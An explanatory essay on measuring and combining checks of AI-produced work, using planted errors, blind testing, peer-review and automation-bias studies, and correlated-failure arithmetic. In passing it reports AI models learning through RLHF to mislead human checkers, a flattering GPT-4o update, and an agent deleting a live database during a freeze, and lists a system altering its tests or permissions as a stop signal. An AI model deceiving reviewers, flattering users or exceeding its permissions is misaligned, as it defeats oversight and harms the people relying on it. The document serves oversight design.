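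Rollback means returning to the previous version after a bad result. Before the trial starts, the company should write down which result will trigger a rollback, on what date it will check the results, and who has the authority to stop the trial. Otherwise the manager who wanted the change can keep asking for more time. The company should also practise the rollback, because an old version that nobody has run for a year may no longer work.

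A successful rollback doesn't undo every bad result. A company can restore a database from a copy, but it can't take back an email or make a competitor forget leaked data. If customers leave because of a price increase, some won't return when the company restores the old price.

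## Testing the checkers

If customers leave after a price rise, the company may eventually discover that the analysis behind it was wrong, but it still won't know how many other wrong analyses its reviewer accepted that month. Gates, audits and second opinions all depend on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors the reviewer finds, which few organisations have measured. A company can measure it by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work the reviewer checks.

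### Planting known errors

Suppose the company is thinking of hiring a new reviewer. An expert plants one error in each of 40 sound analyses, and a colleague mixes the analyses into the new reviewer's ordinary work. The reviewer finds 22 of the errors, a catch rate of 55%. With only 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 70%. Halving its width would take about 160 planted errors.

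The company's present reviewer catches 70% of wrong analyses. A reviewer that good would find 22 or fewer out of 40 only about 3% of the time, so the new reviewer is probably worse. Of the 200 important analyses each month, 20 are wrong. If the new reviewer's true rate is 55%, the new reviewer would miss 9 of those instead of 6. With $10,000 at stake per error, the three additional misses would cost the company another $30,000 a month.

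The average can also hide a serious weakness.

| Type of error | Planted | Found | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding mistake | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Unsuitable comparison group | 20 | 5 | 25% |

Automatic checks remove most coding mistakes before the reviewer sees the analyses. If eight in ten of the wrong analyses that remain use an unsuitable comparison group, this reviewer will catch about 37% of all the remaining wrong analyses, not 55%.

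A reviewer who rejects everything would find all 40 errors. To measure false rejections, the test therefore also needs analyses that an expert has confirmed are sound. The reviewer should also have to say what is wrong, because rejecting an analysis for an unclear chart doesn't count as finding the planted error.

### Disguising the test

Forensic laboratories regularly have to test their examiners, but the examiners usually recognise the test from its packaging and paperwork. In a 1977 study, American laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on samples disguised as ordinary casework than on announced tests.

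The Houston Forensic Science Center started using disguised tests in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff invent a suspect with an online name generator, choose a street address in Houston and obtain a real police incident number. The evidence then goes through the police property room like any other. Examiners can see who requested the work, so the requests carry the names of real police officers. From 2015 to 2018, the staff submitted 973 test samples, and examiners recognised 51 of them as tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes case managers, who act as intermediaries between the police and the examiners, as a precondition for such tests.

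The laboratory also has to keep invented evidence out of real investigations. Staff members' fingerprints are in the local database under five false names. The fingerprint tests imitate only burglaries and other non-violent property crimes, because the laboratory doesn't search prints from those cases in state or federal databases. An internal list of staff DNA profiles stops test samples from entering the national DNA database.

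The company can copy most of this.

1. Take the errors from old analyses that turned out to be wrong, since errors that an expert invents may be easier to spot.

2. Rerun the whole analysis with the error in it. If somebody only changes one figure in a table, the text will contradict the table and give the error away.

3. Ask an expert to confirm that the original was sound and that the planted error changes its conclusion.

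4. Send it to the reviewer through the usual channel, with the name of a manager who has agreed to take part.

5. Record its number in a list that the reviewer can't see, and have the delivery software refuse to release anything on that list. At the end of the month, check that all 40 have been withdrawn.

Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when or where. In 2021, maintainers of the Linux operating system banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed code, without permission, to see whether reviewers would notice.

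A test also needs a rule for counting "cannot tell" answers. In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), Houston's examiners worked on 51 disguised test cases, comparing bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. Two examiners had to agree on each conclusion.

| Truth | Comparisons | Right | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 | 0 |
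| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 | 0 |

Every definite conclusion was right, but the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons, or 43%. (Neuman and colleagues give 40.3% because they divide by 558, which includes 29 items unfit for comparison.) Many of these answers were reasonable, because the laboratory had deliberately included some damaged or difficult bullets. But examiners answered "inconclusive" for 74% of the pairs from different guns and only 31% of the pairs from the same gun. If real cases resemble the tests, an "inconclusive" is 2.4 times as likely when the guns are different, so a jury that treats it as neutral ignores evidence in the defendant's favour.

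A laboratory that runs enough tests can also look for types of evidence that its examiners handle badly. According to CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre, Houston placed 376 fingerprints in 144 blind cases over two years, and researchers then examined whether print quality affected the conclusions. Houston's firearms section runs only about one test a month, so it needs over three years to collect 40 cases.

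### What referees find

Medical journals have tested their reviewers in a similar way. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented trial of a migraine drug. That year Fiona Godlee and colleagues added weaknesses to a paper the BMJ had already accepted. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 BMJ reviewers who each received three altered papers over several months.

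| Experiment | Major errors planted | Found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, 203 reports | 10 | About 3.4 |
| Godlee and colleagues, 221 reports | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 |

Referees reported between a quarter and a third of the major errors. About two-thirds of Baxt's reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Godlee's group also hid the authors' names from some reviewers, but this made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

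These counts somewhat understate what the referees noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a BMJ test with eight errors recalled calling the paper unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. An editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. If a referee has a 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, independently, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. In Baxt's experiment, only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended acceptance. But a real manuscript may contain only one serious error, and at the same rate a referee would have a 29% chance of finding it.

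Short training hardly helps reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the next paper, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Six months later the advantage had disappeared. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often (92% and 84%, against 76%), but every paper in the trial was bad, so we can't tell whether they would also have rejected more good papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, found no effect of training on the quality of reports, although the trials differed a lot and the estimate was very uncertain.

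### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images of overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

The same thing happens to professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had radiologists read the same breast X-rays in two settings. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common (*Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*). In a mobile game about airport security, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association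 for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

A test in which half the analyses contain planted errors will probably overstate how many errors the reviewer catches in ordinary work. Testers should spread the planted errors thinly over several months, even though that delays the result.

Researchers don't fully agree on why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who rarely see a target start answering too fast, and that letting them correct their last answer eliminates many of the misses. Two years later, Michael Van Wert and colleagues let observers correct their answers while searching simulated luggage, and the observers still missed many of the rare targets.

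Airports instead address the problem with software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This makes targets less rare, measures each screener's catch rate and gives immediate feedback. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe's group found that short periods with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses afterwards, when targets were rare again.

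The company could try the same thing. If its AI system improves until only 2 of the 200 important analyses are wrong, adding 18 with planted errors would raise the share of wrong ones from 1% to about 9% and cost $3,600 in fees. Nobody has shown that this works as well for people who spend an hour on each analysis as for people who spend a few seconds on each bag. It would probably also lead checkers to reject more correct analyses, because people become more willing to report a target when they see targets often.

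### When an AI system has already answered

A reviewer who starts from a finished answer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept that answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time and very experienced ones 45%.

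Checkers who know about AI systems' faults can still be misled by them. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six diagnostic cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half could consult sound advice from a language model, and they scored 85% for their diagnostic reasoning. The other half could consult advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73%.

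Agents that act on a user's computer often ask for permission first. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The share of harmful requests they approve matters more, but Anthropic did not report it. Anthropic did test a program it had built to make these decisions for users, and the program let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A company could measure how often its own employees approve harmful requests by having the agent occasionally ask to do something it obviously shouldn't, in a copy of the system where approval has no effect.

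Habitual approval does more damage if developers train the model on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in 2024, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Nobody told the models to deceive anyone, and the training made them no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs. But when people had a few minutes to check each answer, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

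A similar problem later appeared in GPT-4o, a widely used model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably contributed. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in trials liked it and the company released it. Developers now also train models heavily on tasks that a program can check. This avoids the weaknesses of human raters, but the tests have weaknesses too.

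A model that can talk to its reviewer may be harder still to judge. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The effect may not be the same size when the task is to convince a statistician that a comparison group is suitable rather than to change a voter's opinion. But in a 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A reviewer who has doubts should therefore ask the system for a file or a calculation rather than discuss the verdict with it.

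### Do checkers lose their skill?

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that people can oversee an AI system only if they keep practising the work it has taken over. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The article supports its argument partly with test scores showing how fast AI systems have improved, but those scores don't measure whether people have become worse at the work.

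The best-known direct evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI assistance for finding growths in the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The clinics did not randomly choose which patients to examine without AI, and other things may have changed in those months, so the AI may not explain the entire drop.

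People may also fail to acquire the skill in the first place. In an Anthropic experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers, mostly junior, learned an unfamiliar software library. Those randomly assigned an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, while the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. This could mean fewer skilled reviewers in the future, but the programmers were tested the same day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would last.

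However, in a Google DeepMind study that asked paid online workers to check facts, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of workers. So checking can itself be good practice, at least for beginners and for tasks that mostly involve looking things up. Some of the rise may have come from less accurate workers dropping out.

Loss of skill probably happens in some jobs, but nobody has established how fast it happens or whether it affects people's ability to judge work as much as their ability to do it. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise without autopilot. At the company, each reviewer could do one analysis a month from the raw data. Planted errors would show whether the reviewer's catch rate is falling despite the practice.

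### Remedies and their measured effects

A reviewer can record a verdict before seeing the AI system's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often with steps like this than when they were shown the advice with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, recording a provisional diagnosis first made them agree with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore makes reviewers more independent, which isn't always an improvement if the AI system is usually right.

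**Requiring reasons.** *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that people write a justification in their own words before approving something important, but it presents no new data. The closest evidence is an experiment from 2000 by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which students monitored a simulated flight with an unreliable automated aid. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors than the others. A comment box that nobody reads probably doesn't have this effect, since a reviewer can type "looks fine".

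**Limiting the workload.** US rules allow a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. In a small study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), five radiologists read some scans at their normal speed and others about twice as fast. The rate of major misses was 10% at normal speed and 27% at the faster speed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops recorded which approaches people found satisfying, but not how many errors each approach caught.

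**Using people where the system is weak.** The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach most carefully. Its raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

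Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Showing its verdict and reasoning made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Arguments for both sides made no clear difference. Only search results with selected quotations helped without doing harm. With them, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be chance.

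With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, and the unaided verdicts came from an earlier round, when the raters had less practice. In the last round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. The quotations no longer improved the raters' accuracy, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence lowered it.

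At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 sentences still have the wrong verdict. Roughly 125 of them are among the 1,638 where the AI was confident and no person checked. Better assistance for the raters can't reduce those 125 errors, so a company that divides the work this way should also plant errors among the analyses its system is confident about.

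## Combining the checks into one procedure

Once the company has measured how often its reviewer misses errors, it can estimate how many errors all its checks catch together. Their separate catch rates aren't enough for this estimate, because two checks that miss the same errors protect the company little better than one.

### One month from start to finish

The AI system writes 1,000 analyses, of which 100 are wrong. Automatic tests catch 40 of the wrong ones, leaving 960 analyses, 60 of them wrong. The gate sends the 200 that support important decisions to the reviewer, who charges $200 per analysis and catches 14 of the 20 that are wrong. Of the other 760, 40 are wrong. The reviewer audits a random 100 of the 760 and finds about 4 of the roughly 5 wrong ones in that sample. About 42 wrong analyses get through, including 6 that support important decisions, and the reviewer's fees come to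 $60,000.

If the reviewer instead read all 1,000 analyses and the company ran no tests, 30 wrong analyses would get through, about 10 of them with important errors, at a cost of $200,000. The combined procedure lets through more errors but fewer important ones. The table uses the earlier costs of $10,000 for an important error, $1,500 for a minor one and $1,000 for a false rejection. It leaves out the cost of writing and maintaining the tests.

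| Policy | Important and minor errors left | Reviewer's fees | False rejections | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 33 and 67 | $0 | $0 | $433,000 | $433,000 |
| Review all 1,000 | 10 and 20 | $200,000 | $45,000 | $130,000 | $375,000 |
| Tests only | 20 and 40 | $0 | $0 | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| Tests, then review the 200 | 6 and 40 | $40,000 | $9,000 | $120,000 | $169,000 |
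| Tests, review and audit | 6 and 36 | $60,000 | $14,000 | $114,000 | $188,000 |

The audit adds $19,000 to the total cost because it catches only a few inexpensive errors, but it helps the company see whether the error rate has risen. If the share of wrong minor analyses rose from 5% to 15%, the extra errors would cost about $111,000 a month, and without an audit the company might not notice.

This version leaves out the rubric. Suppose a grader applies the rubric to the 760 minor analyses at $15 each and rejects 24 wrong and 18 sound ones, as before. Only about 20 wrong analyses get through, fewer than if the reviewer had read everything. But the rubric costs about $29,000, including false rejections, and prevents about $33,000 in losses, so it barely pays for itself. Once the system has learned to satisfy the rubric without doing better work, the rubric costs more than it saves.

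The figure of 10 important errors assumes that the tests catch 40% of the errors in both groups, which means about 33 of the original 100 were important. If the tests still caught 40 errors in all, but caught 60% of the important ones, only 4 important errors would remain after the review. If the tests caught no important errors, 10 would remain, the same as when the reviewer reads everything.

All these figures also assume that the reviewer catches 70% of the errors the tests miss, which is probably too optimistic if the reviewer, like the tests, is best at finding coding mistakes. Suppose the 70 errors that the reviewer catches in the original 1,000 are 37 of the 40 that the tests can find and 33 of the other 60. The reviewer then catches only 55% of the errors the tests miss, so 9 important errors get through instead of 6. The tests still save the company a lot of money, but on the important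 analyses they catch almost no errors that the reviewer would miss.

### Why miss rates cannot be multiplied

If three checks are independent and each misses 30% of errors, together they miss 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if all three miss the same 20% of errors and each also misses 12.5% of the rest, together they miss at least 20%. Each check still misses 30% on its own (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so testing them individually would not reveal the difference.

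| Number of checks | Errors missed if the checks are independent | Errors missed if 20% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

Replacing the third check with a worse one that misses half of all errors, but does so independently of the other two, reduces the share of errors that all three miss to about 10.6%, roughly half what it was before. Dung and Mai (2025) likewise argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers choosing methods for making AI systems safe should often prefer one that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances.

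Checks can also miss the same errors because some work is hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability. In the formula, *b* is the chance that the system gets a particular task wrong, and *t* is the chance that the checker misses the error if there is one. Both vary from task to task.

share of work that is wrong and accepted = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

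The covariance is positive when the checker misses most on the tasks that the system often gets wrong. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 analyses are simple counts and 200 are claims about causes.

| | Simple counts | Claims about causes | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Chance that the reviewer misses an error | 10% | 35% | 15% on average |
| Wrong and accepted | 2 | 28 | 30 |

If the company planted errors in randomly chosen analyses, the reviewer would miss 15% of them. The company would then expect 15 wrong analyses to get through, but 30 actually do. Ghanem proposes measuring this gap by dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. Here the ratio is 30% / 15%, or 2, while an independent checker would have a ratio of 1. The gap is one more reason to take planted errors from the system's own past mistakes. The company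 should also record which planted errors get past every check.

Ghanem expects a higher ratio when the same kind of model does the work and checks it, but presents no new experiment. The closest evidence comes from comparing separately written versions of the same program. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

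Most of the faulty programs mishandled two of the specification's 15 conditions, which required the smallest circle containing three points. Many used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form an obtuse triangle. This mistake appeared in programs by different AI systems and in different programming languages.

Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a group could outvote it. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

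*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Having five programs vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

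### The Swiss cheese model

Safety professionals often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that the psychologist James Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched the first version of the model on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Rob Lee, an air-safety investigator, later suggested the cheese image.

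Leveson, who had run the 1986 experiment, objected that the model assumes independent barriers. Sidney Dekker argued that it encourages people to improve each part separately and neglect the system as a whole. The company could easily make that mistake. A reviewer who knows that tests have already checked the code may stop looking at it, so adding the tests could weaken the review.

Larouzee and Le Coze reply that such critics concentrate on the simplified drawing that Reason published in 2000. His earlier versions showed how managers' decisions weaken defences throughout an organisation, which helps to explain why the holes in those defences line up. If a manager halves the time for each analysis, the reviewer will probably miss more errors in both the review of important work and the random audit. The audit may then find fewer errors while more are getting through.

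AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model* uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The barriers against it include rules for labelling X-rays, marking the site with the patient, and checking the mark in the operating room. If a mislabelled X-ray led someone to mark the wrong side, a later check that only confirms the mark would repeat the mistake. Asking the patient before the anaesthetic is a better check, because the answer doesn't depend on the X-ray.

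The Swiss cheese model is a good reminder that every check has weaknesses, but nobody can use it to calculate how many errors get through. People also understand it differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 health-care professionals who said they knew the model well. When he asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. Either can help, but a new check adds very little if it misses the same errors as the existing ones.

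### Choosing checks that fail differently

The last column of the table shows what the next check has to cover.

| Method | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or tests | Correct answers that the system cannot see or change | Coding mistakes, wrong totals | Faults that no test covers, such as an unsuitable method |
| Formal proof | A precise statement, written as code | Any invalid step | A statement that means something else, mistakes in the written argument |
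| Rubric | An expert to write it and a grader who can apply it | Missing steps and information | Steps done badly, faults that no criterion mentions |
| Gate | Estimates of risk and loss | Nothing by itself, but directs reviewers to costly errors | Confident errors, misjudged risks |
| Random audit | A complete list and a capable auditor | Common errors, rising error rates | Rare disasters |
| Critic or debate | A judge who can check an objection | Faults that are easier to recognise than to find | Faults that neither side can locate |
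| Red team | A scope, a budget and access | Failures in unusual situations | Attacks that nobody thought of |
| Blinded second opinion | An independent expert | One person's mistakes and biases | Mistakes that both experts make |
| Outcome check | Clear, early results and survivable failures | Effects of facts missing from the records | Slow, rare or ambiguous failures |
| Planted errors | Sound work and realistic faults | Weak checkers | Weaknesses on faults that nobody planted |

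A second set of automatic tests would probably miss the same unsuitable methods as the first. The company would do better to have a reviewer write down the right comparison before reading the analysis, and to run a small trial before changing a price for everyone.

### The order of decisions for a new task

1. The person who will use the work writes down the question and what they will do with each possible answer. Ghanem points out that automatic checks compare work with a stated requirement, so they can't reveal that the requirement itself is wrong.

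2. The company asks how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. It makes the action reversible if it can, and otherwise adds it to the list of actions that somebody must always examine.

3. It compares the time available with the time a proper review takes. If there is too little, it sets limits in advance. For example, the system may change prices by up to 2% every hour, but larger changes must wait for a person.

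4. It lists the ways the work could be wrong, including through data that an outsider could manipulate. Beside each it writes the cheapest check that would reveal the fault, preferably one that a program can carry out.

5. For the faults that remain, it looks for a check that doesn't rely on the same model, data or person as the earlier ones.

6. It sends work to a reviewer when the loss the review would prevent is greater than its price, and audits a random sample of the rest. An expert repeats a few of the audited analyses from the raw data, in case the auditor and the reviewer overlook the same things.

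7. It plants errors to measure each check. During the first weeks it should examine far more work than the formula recommends, because it doesn't yet know any of the error rates.

8. Before the first real batch, it decides which results will lead to closer checking or a stop, and who can order one.

### Records

For each analysis, the company should store the question, the versions of the model, instructions and data, the risk class and who set it, and the result of every check. It should also record the reviewer's first verdict, any later change and the reason for it, how long the review took, and what happened when somebody used the work. If the company later learns that a method was unsuitable, it can find every earlier analysis that used it.

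The monthly summary should compare the number of analyses the reviewer rejected with the expected number. At the rates above, the expected number is about 23 of the 200 important analyses, 14 of them wrong and 9 sound. If the reviewer rejects only 2, either the system has improved greatly or the reviewer has stopped reading, and planted errors can show which.

### When to tighten and when to stop

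Factories use fixed rules to decide when to inspect more strictly, so that nobody has to argue about each bad batch. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises the rules in an international standard for inspection by sampling. Inspectors switch to tighter inspection when two batches fail within five consecutive batches. They return to normal after five batches in a row pass, and discontinue inspection if five batches fail under the tighter rules. The standard also covers data, records and administrative procedures, provided the series of batches is long enough (ISO, 1999). The newer edition, ISO (2026), is the one to consult for formal compliance.

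The company could treat each week's minor analyses as a batch and audit 25 of them. The batch fails if the reviewer finds three or more real errors. If 5% of the minor analyses are wrong, about 6% of batches fail, and the chance of two failures in five weeks is about 3.5%. If 15% are wrong, about half the batches fail, and the chance of two failures in five weeks is about 81%. To tighten the checks, the company could audit 50 analyses a week and send every claim about causes to the reviewer. After five failures under the tighter rules, it should stop using unreviewed minor analyses until it has found the cause of the failures.

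Some signs call for action straight away.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A wrong analysis leads to an action that nobody can undo | Stop all such actions and find out how the analysis passed each check |
| The vendor changes the model, or the company changes its instructions or data | Tighten until the company has measured the new error rates |
| Two unrelated analyses contain the same fault | Hold all work that uses the same method, and search the earlier work |
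| The reviewer finds far fewer planted errors than before | Have someone else re-examine a sample of recent acceptances |
| The automatic tests suddenly reject 5 analyses a month instead of 40 | Give the tests known wrong work before concluding that the system has improved |
| The system changes a test, a log or its own permissions | Stop it and preserve the records |

The person who can stop the system should not need permission from the manager waiting for the result. The company also needs another way to answer urgent questions while the system is stopped, or it will be under pressure to restart too soon.

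### Software for someone who cannot program

Wentworth's uncle, who commissioned an app for his septic tank business, could now ask an AI system to write it. His confidence that the app was secure would be weak evidence that it was. Ghanem cites a 2023 experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Newer models may write safer code, but the uncle still couldn't tell whether his app was secure by using it.

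The uncle should start with the harm he can't undo. In 2025 an AI agent deleted a company's live database although its users had declared a freeze on changes. The company restored the data from a backup, and the vendor later separated test data from live data. The uncle should likewise keep a daily backup where the agent can't reach it, and try restoring it before he relies on the app. He can't take back leaked records, so he should use established services for passwords and payments and store as little personal information as possible.

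Next he can enter thirty old jobs and compare the app's schedules and bills with his paper records. He should include awkward ones, such as a cancelled visit or two customers with the same name. A security scanner can look for common weaknesses, but it doesn't test the firm's own rules, such as letting drivers see addresses but not bank details. He should pay a specialist for a few hours to test whether users can reach records they shouldn't see. Finally, one driver uses the app for a month while the office keeps its paper system. If the app loses a job or shows a driver the wrong customer's details, they go back to paper until someone has fixed and retested the app.

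### A long proof on an editor's desk

An editor who receives a 300-page AI-written proof can't learn much from a month's trial, because a false theorem may do no visible harm for years. But the editor may be able to get a formal proof, while the uncle can't get a formal proof that his app is convenient.

The editor first decides whether the journal is publishing only the theorem or also the method. If the submission includes a formal proof, a specialist audits it like any other answer key. A formal proof that passes the audit establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

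The editor can have a model check the argument piece by piece and list possible errors. Two referees then check it without seeing that list or each other's reports. They start with the steps that most of the proof depends on and any that are explained too briefly. Afterwards, they read the model's list, which may include something they both missed.

The editor should also limit the referees' work in advance. If they find a gap in a central step, they should stop reading until the authors repair it. If there is no formal proof and nobody competent is willing to read the argument, the editor should return the paper without judging whether it is correct.
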